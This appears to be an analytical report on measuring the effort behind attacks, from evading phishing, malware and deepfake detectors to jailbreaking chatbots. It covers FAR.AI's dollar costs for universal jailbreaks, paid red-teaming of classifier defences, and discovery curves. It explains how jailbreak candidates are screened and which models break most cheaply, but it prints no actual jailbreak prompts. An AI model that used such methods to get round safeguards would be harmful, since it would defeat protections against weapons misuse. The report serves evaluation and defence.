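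### A competition to evade phishing detectors

The third case study has better data on effort. Contestants in a 2021 competition had to alter ten phishing pages so that seven detectors would accept them, without changing how the pages looked. They could submit pages and see each detector's score, but knew nothing about how the detectors worked. The contest lasted 42 days. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors, and the organisers ranked these teams by the number of queries they used.

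| Rank | Queries | First submission | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 320 | day 31 | day 42 |
| 2 | 343 | day 31 | day 41 |
| 3 | 608 | day 5 | day 12 |
| 4 | 9,982 | day 17 | by day 42 |

The winners' attack took the fewest resources by the usual research measure, but the third-placed entry probably took less working time. One person finished that entry in 12 days, while the winners, a team of two, finished on day 42, the last day. That is 12 person-days against 84, or seven times as many (Apruzzese and colleagues say eight). Both totals are upper limits, because nobody recorded working hours and the winners may have spent weeks not working on the attack. In the general Common Criteria table, 12 days would score 2 points for elapsed time and 42 days would score 7.

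The fourth-place team used about 30 times as many queries as the winners, but probably automated most of them and may have done the least work by hand. The winners had considered a similar approach, training a copy of the detectors, but dropped it when they saw on the public scoreboard that another team needed only a few hundred queries. They relied instead on their expert knowledge of how web pages are built.

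None of these were zero-knowledge attacks, because the contestants could see the detectors' scores. The competition shows only that people who know web pages well can beat detectors they know very little about. An attack that needs no inside information can therefore still score points for expertise.

Apruzzese and colleagues add a similar example from a 2020 malware competition. Defenders first submitted detectors, which had to catch at least 90% of malicious programs with no more than 1% false alarms. Attackers then tried to get 50 malicious programs past them. The winning detector stopped 77% of the submitted programs overall and had a layer designed to notice attackers who were probing it. But the winning attackers got all 50 programs past every detector, including that one, using a simple, known method of disguise.

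### How much access do attackers have?

Many research attacks assume access that outsiders don't get. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and asked what a third party could see or change in one of their own projects. The most common answer, from 32.8%, was that outsiders could send inputs to the model and see its outputs, but had no access to the model itself or its training data. Another 25.1% said outsiders had no access at all.

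Only 4.1% described a system open to white-box evasion, while 34.6% described one open to black-box evasion. The benchmark *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) likewise calls white-box attacks on these detectors largely unrealistic, because systems in use rarely expose their internals.

Grosse and colleagues also compared how many queries outsiders may send with how many published attacks need. The right-hand column covers 11 papers on black-box evasion.

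| Queries allowed or needed | Respondents who allow this many | Papers whose attack needs this many |
|---|---|---|
| none | 36.5% | – |
| under 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| unlimited | 15.6% | – |

The remaining 19.1% gave no answer. Most of the published attacks need between 100 and 1,000 queries, but few companies set a limit in that range. They tend to allow either hardly any queries or unlimited queries. An attack that needs 1,000 queries would be possible against the about 24% of systems that allow at least that many. The bank's app, which locks after three failures, belongs with the systems that allow fewer than 100.

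The survey measures the access that companies intend to give, not what an attacker might get by theft or bribery. The respondents also worked on all kinds of AI, not just detectors. The researchers recruited them through social media, online communities and personal contacts. The percentages are therefore a rough guide, but they suggest that few attackers start with the white-box access that many experiments assume.

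### The cheapest route

Berghoff and colleagues, who work at Germany's cybersecurity agency, treat the cost of a successful attack as the best available guide to whether anyone will attempt it. They argue that attackers will very probably bypass the AI system if they can reach their goal more cheaply without attacking it. An attacker who wants to get into a bank account, for example, may find it easier to trick the customer into approving a payment than to fool the liveness check.

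The cost of an attack depends partly on how much of it a computer can do and on whether someone has to be physically present. An attack that works in a laboratory may also be more expensive in the real world, where the attacker can't control the conditions. Once the defender blocks the cheapest route, the attacker recalculates and may turn to methods he had previously ignored, including attacks on the model. We can therefore use cost to predict which attacks will come first, but it is no reason to think that the later ones would fail.

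Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, made a related argument in a public exchange in July 2022, which Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce. He argued that an attacker needs a tool that produces many different attacks with no common trace, as well as the changes that fool a detector, and that calculating those changes is not the expensive part. Berlin bet that if someone used most of the published attacks on a large scale, Sophos would block them within a few hours and the attacker would have to rewrite the tool.

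The researcher Battista Biggio replied that such work was meant to expose insecure designs, not to beat a complete commercial product. Apruzzese and colleagues think the two men had different attackers in mind. Berlin's attacker attacks in bulk and so leaves analysts plenty of examples to study. The attackers in research papers are often more discreet, and a company may have few or no examples of their attacks.

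### Tests on the same detector

To compare attacks fairly, researchers have to try them on the same detector. Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues did this with seven detectors of AI-generated images in *RAID* (2025). As a control, they added random noise to the images, which takes no knowledge of any detector. They also calculated changes that would fool six of the detectors at once and tried the altered images on the seventh. In a third test, they attacked each detector with full access to it.

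An attack's success rate here is the percentage by which it lowers the detector's AUROC, not the share of fakes that get through. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random fake a higher "fake" score than a random genuine image, so a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1 and a coin toss has 0.5. If an attack lowers the AUROC from 0.9 to 0.45, the success rate is 50% and the detector has become useless. A higher rate would mean that the detector tends to rank genuine images as more suspicious than fakes.

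Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, tested 60 detectors of manipulated faces. They used each detector in turn to calculate changes to 2,000 fakes, then tried the altered fakes on all the other detectors. The success rate here is the share of fakes that get past a detector after the changes, counting only those it caught before. They used two kinds of attack, so some rows in the table have two figures.

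| Study | What the attacker knows | Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eddoubi and colleagues | nothing | random noise | 9.8–15.9% |
| Eddoubi and colleagues | six other detectors | changes that fool all six | 64.8–86.8% |
| Eddoubi and colleagues | the target itself | changes that fool the target | 91.6–100% |
| Mamede and colleagues | one other detector | changes that fool that detector (average) | 7.2% or 19.5% |
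| Mamede and colleagues | 30 to 40 detectors unlike the target | best of 60 to 80 versions of each fake | 64.5% |
| Mamede and colleagues | the 59 other detectors | best of 118 versions of each fake | 96.4% |
| Mamede and colleagues | the target itself | changes that fool the target | 99.8% or nearly 100% |

In both studies, the success rate rises steeply with the attacker's knowledge of the detector. The attacks based on other detectors are the most useful for judging effort, because the attacker needs no access to the target but has to build or download a similar detector. An attacker who picks a single substitute blindly will usually fail. In Mamede and colleagues' tests, choosing a substitute with the same basic architecture as the target raised the success rate of one attack by about 22 percentage points. For the other attack, using a substitute that started from the same kind of pretrained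 model as the target mattered more, and added about 21 points. A developer who announces which public model a detector is based on may therefore save an attacker a lot of work.

The figures of 64.5% and 96.4% are upper limits, because a fake counts as successful if any of its versions gets through, and an attacker who can't query the target has no way of knowing which version that is. Trying 60 versions of one video is realistic on a website that allows unlimited uploads, but not on the bank's app.

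The success rates of Eddoubi and colleagues' images also varied a lot on nine detectors outside the original seven, from 12.6% to 81.1% with a medium-sized change. The lowest rate is no better than what random noise achieved on the original seven.

A certifier might not consider this attack very sophisticated. Calculating the changes took 8 hours on one graphics chip. The researchers had also retrained four of the detectors, which took up to 18 hours each on four chips, so the computing would fit into a week. If an expert could repeat the work in that time with public information and unlimited access, the attack would score 1 point for time and 6 for expertise on the general Common Criteria table. The total of 7 is in the Basic band. If the evaluator counted the chips as specialised equipment, the total would be 11, which is Enhanced-Basic. Devising the method would add to the total, but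 researchers have already published it.

### Ordinary processing

Compression is a better model of what a careless attacker would do than random noise, because most images that circulate online have been compressed. Compression discards fine detail to save space, and some detectors depend on that detail. In tests for *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?* (2025), one accuracy score of an older detector fell to 0.8% after ordinary JPEG compression. The problem also affects newer detectors. *TextRich* (2026) tested detectors on images containing a lot of text, such as posters and screenshots, made with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. The best detector did very well on the original files but was much less reliable after JPEG compression. Someone who posts such an image on a platform that compresses uploads may get past a detector without knowing it exists.

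Compression can also ruin a sophisticated attack. *TIGA* (2026) reports that after fairly heavy compression, only 2.43% of the images altered by one established attack and 29.43% of those altered by another still passed as real. The paper's own attack changes the content of the picture instead of adding a fine pattern, and over 97% of its images passed after even heavier compression. Attackers who want an attack to survive normal use may therefore have to design it for that, which takes more work than the basic laboratory version.

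*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) compares compression and optimised changes on the same three detectors. Compression alone made these detectors worse, but optimised changes worked better as an attack. When the two were combined, a little compression helped the detectors slightly because it damaged the attacker's changes, but stronger compression cancelled out this benefit. The altered fakes generally still passed.

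Results for malware depend heavily on the detector. In *Hardware-Assisted Multi-Stage Ransomware Detection with Adaptive Machine Learning* (2026), simple methods of disguising code reduced one detector's accuracy from 78.4% to 59.9%, not much better than guessing. The paper's own detector, trained on similar disguises, lost only 4.1%, leaving its accuracy at 88.3%. In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026), existing programs that automatically alter malware to evade detection could not consistently get past most of ten leading antivirus products, but some other products were highly vulnerable. An attacker who sends the same file to many companies needs only a few of them to use a weak product.

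These experiments support the claim that many detectors are bad enough for cheap attacks to be sufficient, but not that cheap attacks work as well as sophisticated ones on a given detector. The gap between the two kinds of attack may be smaller than the table suggests, because researchers put far more care into their optimised attacks than into the simple ones they use for comparison. Mamede and colleagues also leave out every fake that the detector missed before any alteration. Their detectors had an average AUROC of only 0.63 on faces from a different dataset, so many unaltered fakes would probably have gone undetected.

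### Defences that fail against adaptive attacks

The case for taking sophisticated attacks seriously goes back to Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), which defines three levels of attacker knowledge. A defence can withstand a zero-knowledge attacker, who is unaware of the detector, and still fail against attackers at the other two levels.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) studied Android malware detectors, some of which have a second model that checks for signs of tampering. Their adaptive attack, designed to fool both models at once, beat four such defences more than 90% of the time with fewer than ten changes to an app's features, and every time with 20.

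Their most striking result is against PAD-SMA, a defence that had held 15 attacks to success rates below 16.55% in an earlier evaluation. The new attack succeeded 94.56% of the time with no limit on the number of changes, and 36.34% of the time with fewer than ten. The 15 earlier attacks also used the model's internals, so that knowledge probably doesn't explain the increase. In Jafari and Shameli-Sendi's tests, two existing attacks reached about 80%. Much of the increase therefore seems to come from running attacks more carefully, with settings chosen for the defence. This takes time and expertise, even though the attacker's formal level of knowledge stays the same.

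These white-box attacks alter the list of features that a detector reads. An attacker would still have to turn the altered list into a working app, so the results don't show that criminals could easily exploit the weakness.

In some real cases, an attack fails because the attacker doesn't know about the detector. Apruzzese and colleagues mention FlowLens, a system that identifies websites from patterns in network traffic. Its developers first tested it against attackers who didn't know it existed, and the attacks failed. Apruzzese and colleagues welcome such tests, because careless attackers are the most common kind and a defence that stops them is useful. Berghoff and colleagues warn, however, that a defence that works only while its design is secret can give a false sense of security, and they advise developers to assume that attackers will learn how it works.

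### Are sophisticated attacks rare or just hard to see?

Few sophisticated attacks appear in the records. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". This could mean such attacks are rare, but the database contains only incidents that somebody noticed, understood and reported.

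The phishing case study has a similar problem, because the researchers looked only at pages the detector was uncertain about. An optimised attack is usually designed to make the detector confidently wrong. If one had worked, the detector would have accepted the page and no analyst would have seen it. The sample was therefore more likely to contain clumsy attacks than good ones.

In *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024) avoided part of this problem by studying pages that detectors had missed. They ran seven detectors on about 451,000 real phishing pages and examined 6,000 failures by hand. Simple methods, such as removing a logo or changing its colours, were common here too, which makes it less likely that the earlier result came only from the sampling. But the pages came from a list of reported phishing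 sites, so a page convincing enough that nobody noticed it was phishing would still be missing.

Ji and colleagues then made their own changes to the logos of 110 well-known sites, some visible and others optimised and hard for a person to notice. Both kinds seriously weakened the detectors that rely on logos, so a phisher facing one of those detectors would not have needed the optimised changes, which take more effort.

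That may be why sophisticated attacks are rare, but if Berghoff and colleagues are right, attackers will move on to them when simple ones stop working. The phishing competition offers a little evidence for this. The person who finished on day 12 set a public target of 608 queries, and two other teams then took more time and care to beat it. However, they were competing for a place on a scoreboard, and criminals can respond to a stronger defence by looking for a weaker victim.

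Whether attackers move on also depends on what a successful attack is worth. A reviewer asked Apruzzese and colleagues about spammers who post rarely and imitate ordinary users. They replied that such spammers are harder to catch but will be rare, because a single spam post earns almost nothing and a careful disguise costs a lot. This reasoning applies less to a bank, where one successful attack might empty an account. Facebook's experience with spam is therefore weak evidence about attacks on liveness checks.

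Company logs probably under-represent sophisticated attacks, but the research literature over-represents them. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 63% used images, only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion, and only 20% included experiments on a system in real use. A paper about removing a logo is also unlikely to impress conference reviewers, even if the attack works well.

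A bank could get a better picture by starting from confirmed fraud cases and tracing them back to the recordings its app accepted. This would include attacks that the detector never flagged as suspicious, though only those that a customer or an auditor discovered.

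## How is the strength of a chatbot's safeguards measured in hours and dollars?

A chatbot's safeguards include training to refuse dangerous requests, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitoring of the model while it works. Evaluators have mostly reported how often attacks succeed. Some now measure the time or money needed to find a universal jailbreak for a domain such as chemical weapons.

A success rate is not much use for comparing models if a determined team can break them all. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a staff member at the UK AI Security Institute, reports that the institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had found a way past the safeguards of every model it had tried by December 2025. Davies's team took about ten minutes to break one model and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, to break another released six months later.

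An attacker also needs only one working method if he can keep using it. Suppose a tester tries 100 methods, and one works on nearly every request while the other 99 never work. The average success rate is about 1%, which sounds safe. But an attacker who finds the working method can get past the safeguards on nearly every request, so the time and money he needs to find it matter more than the average. Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, likewise object that success rates ignore the cost of the attack, although attackers and testers both have limited time and money.

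### A price for each model

In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI published a leaderboard that gives the dollar cost of breaking each model's safeguards. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 known jailbreak techniques, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways, and tested 1,500 of these combinations, or candidates. Software picked 1,000 at random, and an experienced tester put together the other 500.

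The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Each candidate jailbreak started with eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half of a domain's requests, it went on to 24 new ones. If it worked on half of those, it went on to the domain's full set of 72. It counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in at least one domain.

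| Model | Found in 1,000 random candidates | Found in 500 expert-guided candidates | Average cost by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | lower bound only |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | lower bound only |

The average cost is the amount FAR.AI spent on a model divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. The figures imply that the random search cost about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. Gemini's average of $278 is imprecise because the search found only 18 jailbreaks. A 95% confidence interval for that number runs from about 11 to 28, which would put the average cost between about $180 and $440.

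These are charges for using the models, paid in what The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* calls API credits. They exclude the work of collecting the techniques and building the software that combines them. Timm and colleagues therefore say that for attackers without the team's tools, the figures show which models are harder to break, but not what an attack would cost.

### What expert guidance changed

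Expert guidance raised the number of universal jailbreaks from 63 to 385 for Grok and from 18 to 231 for Gemini. These counts understate the difference because the expert had only half as many candidates. The share of candidates that worked rose from 6.3% to 77% for Grok (about twelvefold) and from 1.8% to 46% for Gemini (about 26-fold).

The expert mostly made better use of weaknesses that random search had already exposed. Across the ten combinations of these two models and five domains, the average success rates of the random and expert-guided candidates had a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean the same order. Random search therefore seems a good guide to where a model is weak, but it greatly underestimates how easily a skilled person could break it. The expert didn't tailor the candidates to any particular model, so success rates above 77% may be possible.

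At these odds, an expert would expect to need only one or two candidates to break Grok. The charges for using the model would be small, and most of the cost would be the expert's time, which FAR.AI's prices don't include. A certifier would give points for that expertise.

### The cost formula

Timm and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the simple average. An attacker doesn't need 63 jailbreaks, and many of the 63 may be slight variations on one idea. In an appendix, they therefore estimate what an attacker would spend to find just one jailbreak.

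Their main estimate assumes an attacker who screens candidates before testing them properly. He tries each one on eight requests and drops it if it works on fewer than half. He then tests the survivors on 103 requests in all, including the original eight, and stops at the first that succeeds on at least 75%. The number 103 comes from a standard calculation of sample size. It is meant to give the attacker an 80% chance of recognising a jailbreak that works 85% of the time, with only a 5% risk of accepting one that works 75% of the time. In simplified notation, the expected cost is

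C = c × [8 + s(103 − 8)] × n/W × r

where

- c is the average price of one attempt;
- s is the average chance that a candidate passes the screen;
- n is the number of candidates;
- W is the number of candidates expected to pass both tests, so n/W is roughly how many the attacker has to go through;
- r is a correction for near-duplicates.

Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents and, of 1,000 candidates, 5% pass the screen and 20 would pass both tests. On average, the attacker makes 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75 attempts per candidate and goes through 1,000/20 = 50 candidates, which costs about $32. If r is 2, the estimate doubles to $64.

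To calculate r, Timm and colleagues compare the techniques used by each pair of candidates, ignoring any that all the candidates share. A pair's overlap is the number of techniques both candidates use divided by the number that either uses. For ten equally promising candidates, r is 1 if they have no techniques in common, 5.5 if every pair overlaps by half, and 10 if all ten use the same techniques.

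This correction is debatable. An attacker who draws candidates at random from a fixed pool is just as likely to hit one of ten near-duplicates as one of ten different jailbreaks, so the near-duplicates don't change the attacker's average spending. The correction makes more sense as an allowance for attackers with a different pool, which might not contain the one idea that works.

The other assumed attacker skips the screen and tries every candidate on all 103 requests. In the example, he would make 5,150 attempts instead of about 640, which would raise the estimate from $64 to $515. The table gives FAR.AI's estimates for both attackers.

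| Domain | Grok 4.5, with screening | Grok 4.5, without | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screening | Gemini 3.1 Pro, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

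Screening makes an attack about 5 to 11 times cheaper. It can also change the grade, because FAR.AI calls safeguards weak if an attack costs less than $500, moderate up to $5,000 and strong above that. Gemini's cyber safeguards are moderate if the attacker screens and strong otherwise. It is better to base the grade on an attacker who screens, since screening takes no special skill and saves a lot of money.

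The simple average and the formula can rank domains differently. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a price of $24 for Grok in the cyber domain and calls cyber the model's weakest domain, but by the formula it is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok failed. The correction for near-duplicates may explain the difference, if many of the cyber jailbreaks were alike. The announcement also describes the $58 attack as working in every domain, although Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

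### How much the assumptions matter

Timm and colleagues recalculated the costs, changing one assumption at a time and taking the median across the five domains. With the standard screen of eight requests, the median is $164 for Grok and $393 for Gemini. With screens of one to 30 requests, it ranges from $122 to $323 for Grok and from $285 to $979 for Gemini. The cost is lowest with screens of up to about five requests, because longer screens waste money on candidates that will fail anyway.

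How certain the attacker wants to be matters about as much. He needs only 21 requests, instead of 103, to tell a 75% success rate from 95%, but 441 to tell 75% from 80%. The cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of requests.

The estimated cost of a universal jailbreak falls when it has to work on 90% of requests instead of 60%, even though fewer candidates qualify. The main reason is that the sample-size calculation requires far fewer requests at the higher standard, 25 instead of 142. A lower estimated cost therefore doesn't always mean that the attacker has an easier task.

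Grok was the cheapest to break in all these calculations, followed by Gemini, and Claude and GPT stayed in the strong category. The ranking is therefore much more reliable than the prices.

### What a zero count proves

If n independent tries of candidate jailbreaks all fail, we can be 95% confident that the true share of candidates that work is below about 3/n. This is known as the rule of three. If a share p of all candidates work, the chance that all n tries fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

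For 1,000 random candidates, the limit is 0.3%. An attacker who picks candidates the same way would need to try at least 333 on average. To apply this rule, the formula sets W to 3 when the search finds nothing, which gives FAR.AI's lower bound of $14,200.

This bound is easy to misread:

- It applies to the average attacker, and a lucky one could pay much less. If 0.3% of candidates work, the chance of finding one among the first 100 is about 26%.
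- A share of 0.3% can still be a large number. Out of 100 million combinations, it would be 300,000 working jailbreaks.
- The limit of 0.3% comes from the random candidates alone. Adding the expert's 500 to get a limit of 0.2% would be wrong, because the expert didn't choose them at random.
- The bound covers only combinations of the 67 techniques.

The $14,200 bound is the same for every model in every domain where FAR.AI found nothing, with or without screening. The formula should give different bounds for models with different prices per attempt, and a smaller one for an attacker who screens. The figure looks like a common cap, so it can't show whether Claude Fable 5 is harder to break than GPT-5.6 Sol.

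The announcement stresses the gap between $58 and more than $14,000, but these figures come from different calculations. By the formula alone, the $14,200 bound is about 87 times Grok's median cost of $164. Because $14,200 is a lower bound, the true gap could be larger.

Scoring errors can also produce zeros. FAR.AI used automated judges to decide whether answers gave real help, and checked the judges against 600 human-labelled answers. The judges wrongly flagged 2.3% of the unhelpful answers and missed 23.6% of the helpful ones. At that miss rate, a jailbreak that worked on every request would appear to work on only about 76%, just above the 75% criterion. In biology the judges missed a third of the helpful answers, so the same jailbreak would appear to work on 67% and fail. This calculation is rough, because the judges probably miss fewer answers when a jailbreak works very well. Even so,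 the judges' errors weaken the evidence from the zeros for Grok and Gemini in biology.

FAR.AI tested only fixed candidates, and its most important omission is methods that repeatedly adjust an attack based on the model's responses. Timm and colleagues explain that running such methods on so many candidates and requests would cost too much, but they acknowledge that these methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. The lower bound for Claude and GPT therefore applies to an attacker who does not adapt to the model's responses.

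### Hours reported by paid testers

People learn from their failed attacks, which is one reason to measure the hours they spend. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic paid outside testers to look for universal jailbreaks in successive versions of a defence. The defence uses classifiers, models that check conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

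| Version | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Hours to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 27 (average for the 4 that answered all eight questions) |
| Single classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 100 (for the 1 that answered all eight) |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 33 (average for all 5) |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 30 (for the only one) |

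The reported hours count only the work of testers who succeeded. For the production version, the successful tester reported 30 hours, but all the testers together spent an estimated 1,736. Dividing total effort by the number of discoveries, as FAR.AI does with dollars, gives 1,736 hours per high-risk vulnerability. This is almost 60 times the reported figure because it includes the searches that failed.

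Nobody found an attack that got the production version to answer all eight questions in enough detail. By the rule of three, testers like these would need at least about 580 hours on average to find one. This assumes that discoveries come at a steady rate, which is doubtful if testers get better with practice.

Testers found too few vulnerabilities to rank the later versions. If the production version had the same rate of vulnerabilities as the two-stage version, testers would have had about a 48% chance of finding at most one vulnerability in 198,000 queries. Even at the previous generation's much higher rate, the chance would have been about 12%.

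#### How far can reported hours be trusted?

Cunningham and colleagues asked testers to estimate how long each attack took to develop, and outsiders can't easily check these estimates. A tester might leave out time spent reading or thinking, or include time spent on ideas that failed. The total of 1,736 hours comes from logs of when people used the system, divided into five-minute blocks, so it doesn't rely on memory, but it probably excludes work done away from the system.

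Some people may have joined the programme to get access to the model without testing it, so Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused. A different cut-off would have changed the rate of vulnerabilities per query.

The size of the reward affects how hard people try. The maximum ranged from $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign. A tester who earned $35,000 for 30 hours' work would make more than $1,100 an hour. But if 1,736 hours of combined work produced one such prize, the average would be about $20 an hour, and people who could earn more elsewhere might not take part. An unclaimed prize shows only that these testers didn't find a jailbreak in the time they chose to spend, not that finding one would cost more than $35,000.

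The rules also changed between versions, so an hour spent attacking the production version was not quite equivalent to an hour spent on the first. For the last two versions, Anthropic raised the maximum reward, paid more for attacks that answered every question and less for narrower ones, and replaced four of the eight questions. It also gave testers the marking criteria and the old questions to practise on, which made their work more efficient.

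There is good evidence that a count of zero successful attacks depends on the testers' skill as well as on the defence. In the paid programme, nobody found an attack on the two-stage version that answered all eight questions in enough detail. But experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Expert hours at the UK AI Security Institute

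Using the same team for every test removes some of these differences. Davies's team has tested models from most of the leading developers, and he measures robustness by how long it took to break each one. Besides the improvement from ten minutes to over seven hours, he reports large differences within and between models:

- On one model, finding a universal jailbreak took about 5 hours for requests related to biological weapons, but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests.
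- Between the latest models from different developers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to 5 hours.

A single figure in hours for a whole model would therefore be misleading. Davies attributes the longer times mainly to developers' deliberate work to guard against particular dangers. In data from a public competition, more capable models were only slightly harder to break. Capability, measured by a test of scientific knowledge, explained about 10% of the variation in robustness.

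Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric". The ten-minute result came from a public attack that his team already knew, so it leaves out the work of inventing the attack. His team has also developed more sophisticated attacks as defences have improved. If the team works faster now than it did a year ago, a safeguard that takes seven hours to break today is stronger than one that took seven hours then. All of these times score 0 for elapsed time in the general Common Criteria table because they are under a day.

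### Discovery curves

Talokar and colleagues plot a discovery curve to track how an attacker's chances improve as he keeps trying, which a single average doesn't show. The curve gives the share of harmful tasks on which an attack has succeeded after one strategy, two strategies and so on. They borrowed the method from survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live after treatment.

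If S is the number of the first strategy that succeeds, the curve is D(s) = Pr(S ≤ s). To summarise it in one number, they add up its values to get the restricted mean jailbreak discovery (RMJD):

RMJD = D(1) + D(2) + … + D(m)

where m is the largest number of strategies allowed. Suppose two models both end at 60% after ten strategies. One is already at 60% after the first strategy, so its RMJD is 10 × 0.6 = 6. The other rises by 6 percentage points each time, so its RMJD is 0.06 + 0.12 + … + 0.60 = 3.3. The final success rate is the same, but an attacker would break the model with the higher RMJD much sooner.

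Talokar and colleagues tested AI agents, which can use tools such as email or a web browser, on 176 prompts describing 44 harmful tasks. An automated attacker could try up to ten strategies per prompt, with up to ten messages for each. It adjusted its messages to the agent's replies, so the test included some of the adaptation that FAR.AI left out. Qwen3-Next was the easiest to break, followed by DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The order was the same however many strategies the attacker could try.

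The researchers also scored how much of each harmful task the agent completed. Allowing the attacker ten strategies instead of five raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score from 28.0% to 32.3% and Qwen3-Next's from 67.8% to 72.7%. The first five strategies therefore accounted for most of the harm this attacker could cause with ten.

Researchers can also use the curve to see what makes an attack quicker. At each point, they calculate the hazard, the chance that the next strategy works if all the earlier ones have failed, and compare it between conditions. Talokar and colleagues compared seven languages this way and found no consistent advantage in attacking a model in a language other than English.

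FAR.AI's results also imply a discovery curve, if every random candidate has the same chance of working. At 6.3% per candidate, an attacker targeting Grok 4.5 would have a 48% chance of finding a universal jailbreak within ten candidates and a 96% chance within 50. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 1.8% per candidate, the chances would be 17% and 60%. These curves show the chance of finding one reusable method, whereas Talokar and colleagues count a success on a single task.

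Strategies are an imperfect unit of cost, because one may take two messages and another ten. Prompts on which all ten strategies fail raise the same problem as a zero count, because the researchers know only that these prompts would need more than ten strategies, not whether they would need 11 or 1,000.

### Tests of newer models

FAR.AI's July prices apply to particular versions of each model, and a new version can be stronger in one domain and weaker in another. Testers with expert guidance found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 but none for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the predecessors of the two strongest models, had none in any domain.

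Other tests have since covered newer models. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, gave harmful help on 0.3% of direct requests but up to 99.4% under attack. The security company Gray Swan tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026 for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It reports that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards and a 5.7% chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon's.

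If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 71 attempts on average against GPT-6.2 Astra and 18 against Gemini 4 Neon. We can't convert these figures into FAR.AI's prices without knowing what an attempt costs and whether an attack that works once will work on other requests. The Safety Index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It includes a test of whether refusals hold under common attacks, but it doesn't give the cost of an attack either.

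AI companies may start to grade jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed a rating that covers how easy a jailbreak is to use, how widely it works and how much it adds to the attacker's abilities.

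## How can attacks of different classes be ranked against each other?

A bank that can't fix everything at once needs to rank the attacks it faces, but their difficulty is measured in different units. Evaluators score presentation attacks in points, researchers describe poisoning by the number of poisoned documents, and a jailbreak may have a price in dollars. To rank them together, the bank first needs a common definition of success, such as one fraudulent account. It can then compare the attacks factor by factor, combine the factors into a weighted score, convert the effort into money, or estimate which attacks would be profitable. These methods need different information and sometimes give different results.

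### Dominance

One attack dominates another if it is no more demanding on any factor, succeeds at least as often, and is either less demanding on some factor or succeeds more often. The dominant attack is the greater threat however the bank weights the factors. The table shows five hypothetical ways to open a fraudulent account.

| Attack | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Access | Equipment | Success rate |
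|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photograph | one hour | layman | public | easy | standard | 10% |
| Replayed video | one day | proficient | public | easy | standard | 40% |
| Silicone mask | two weeks | expert | public | easy | specialised | 30% |
| Tailored fake face | eight months | expert | public | easy | specialised | 90% |
| Poisoned training data | three months | expert | sensitive | difficult | standard | 60% |

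The replayed video dominates the mask because it takes less time, skill and equipment, needs no more knowledge or access, and works more often. Dominance doesn't rank any of the other nine pairs. The photograph, for example, takes the least effort but succeeds least often.

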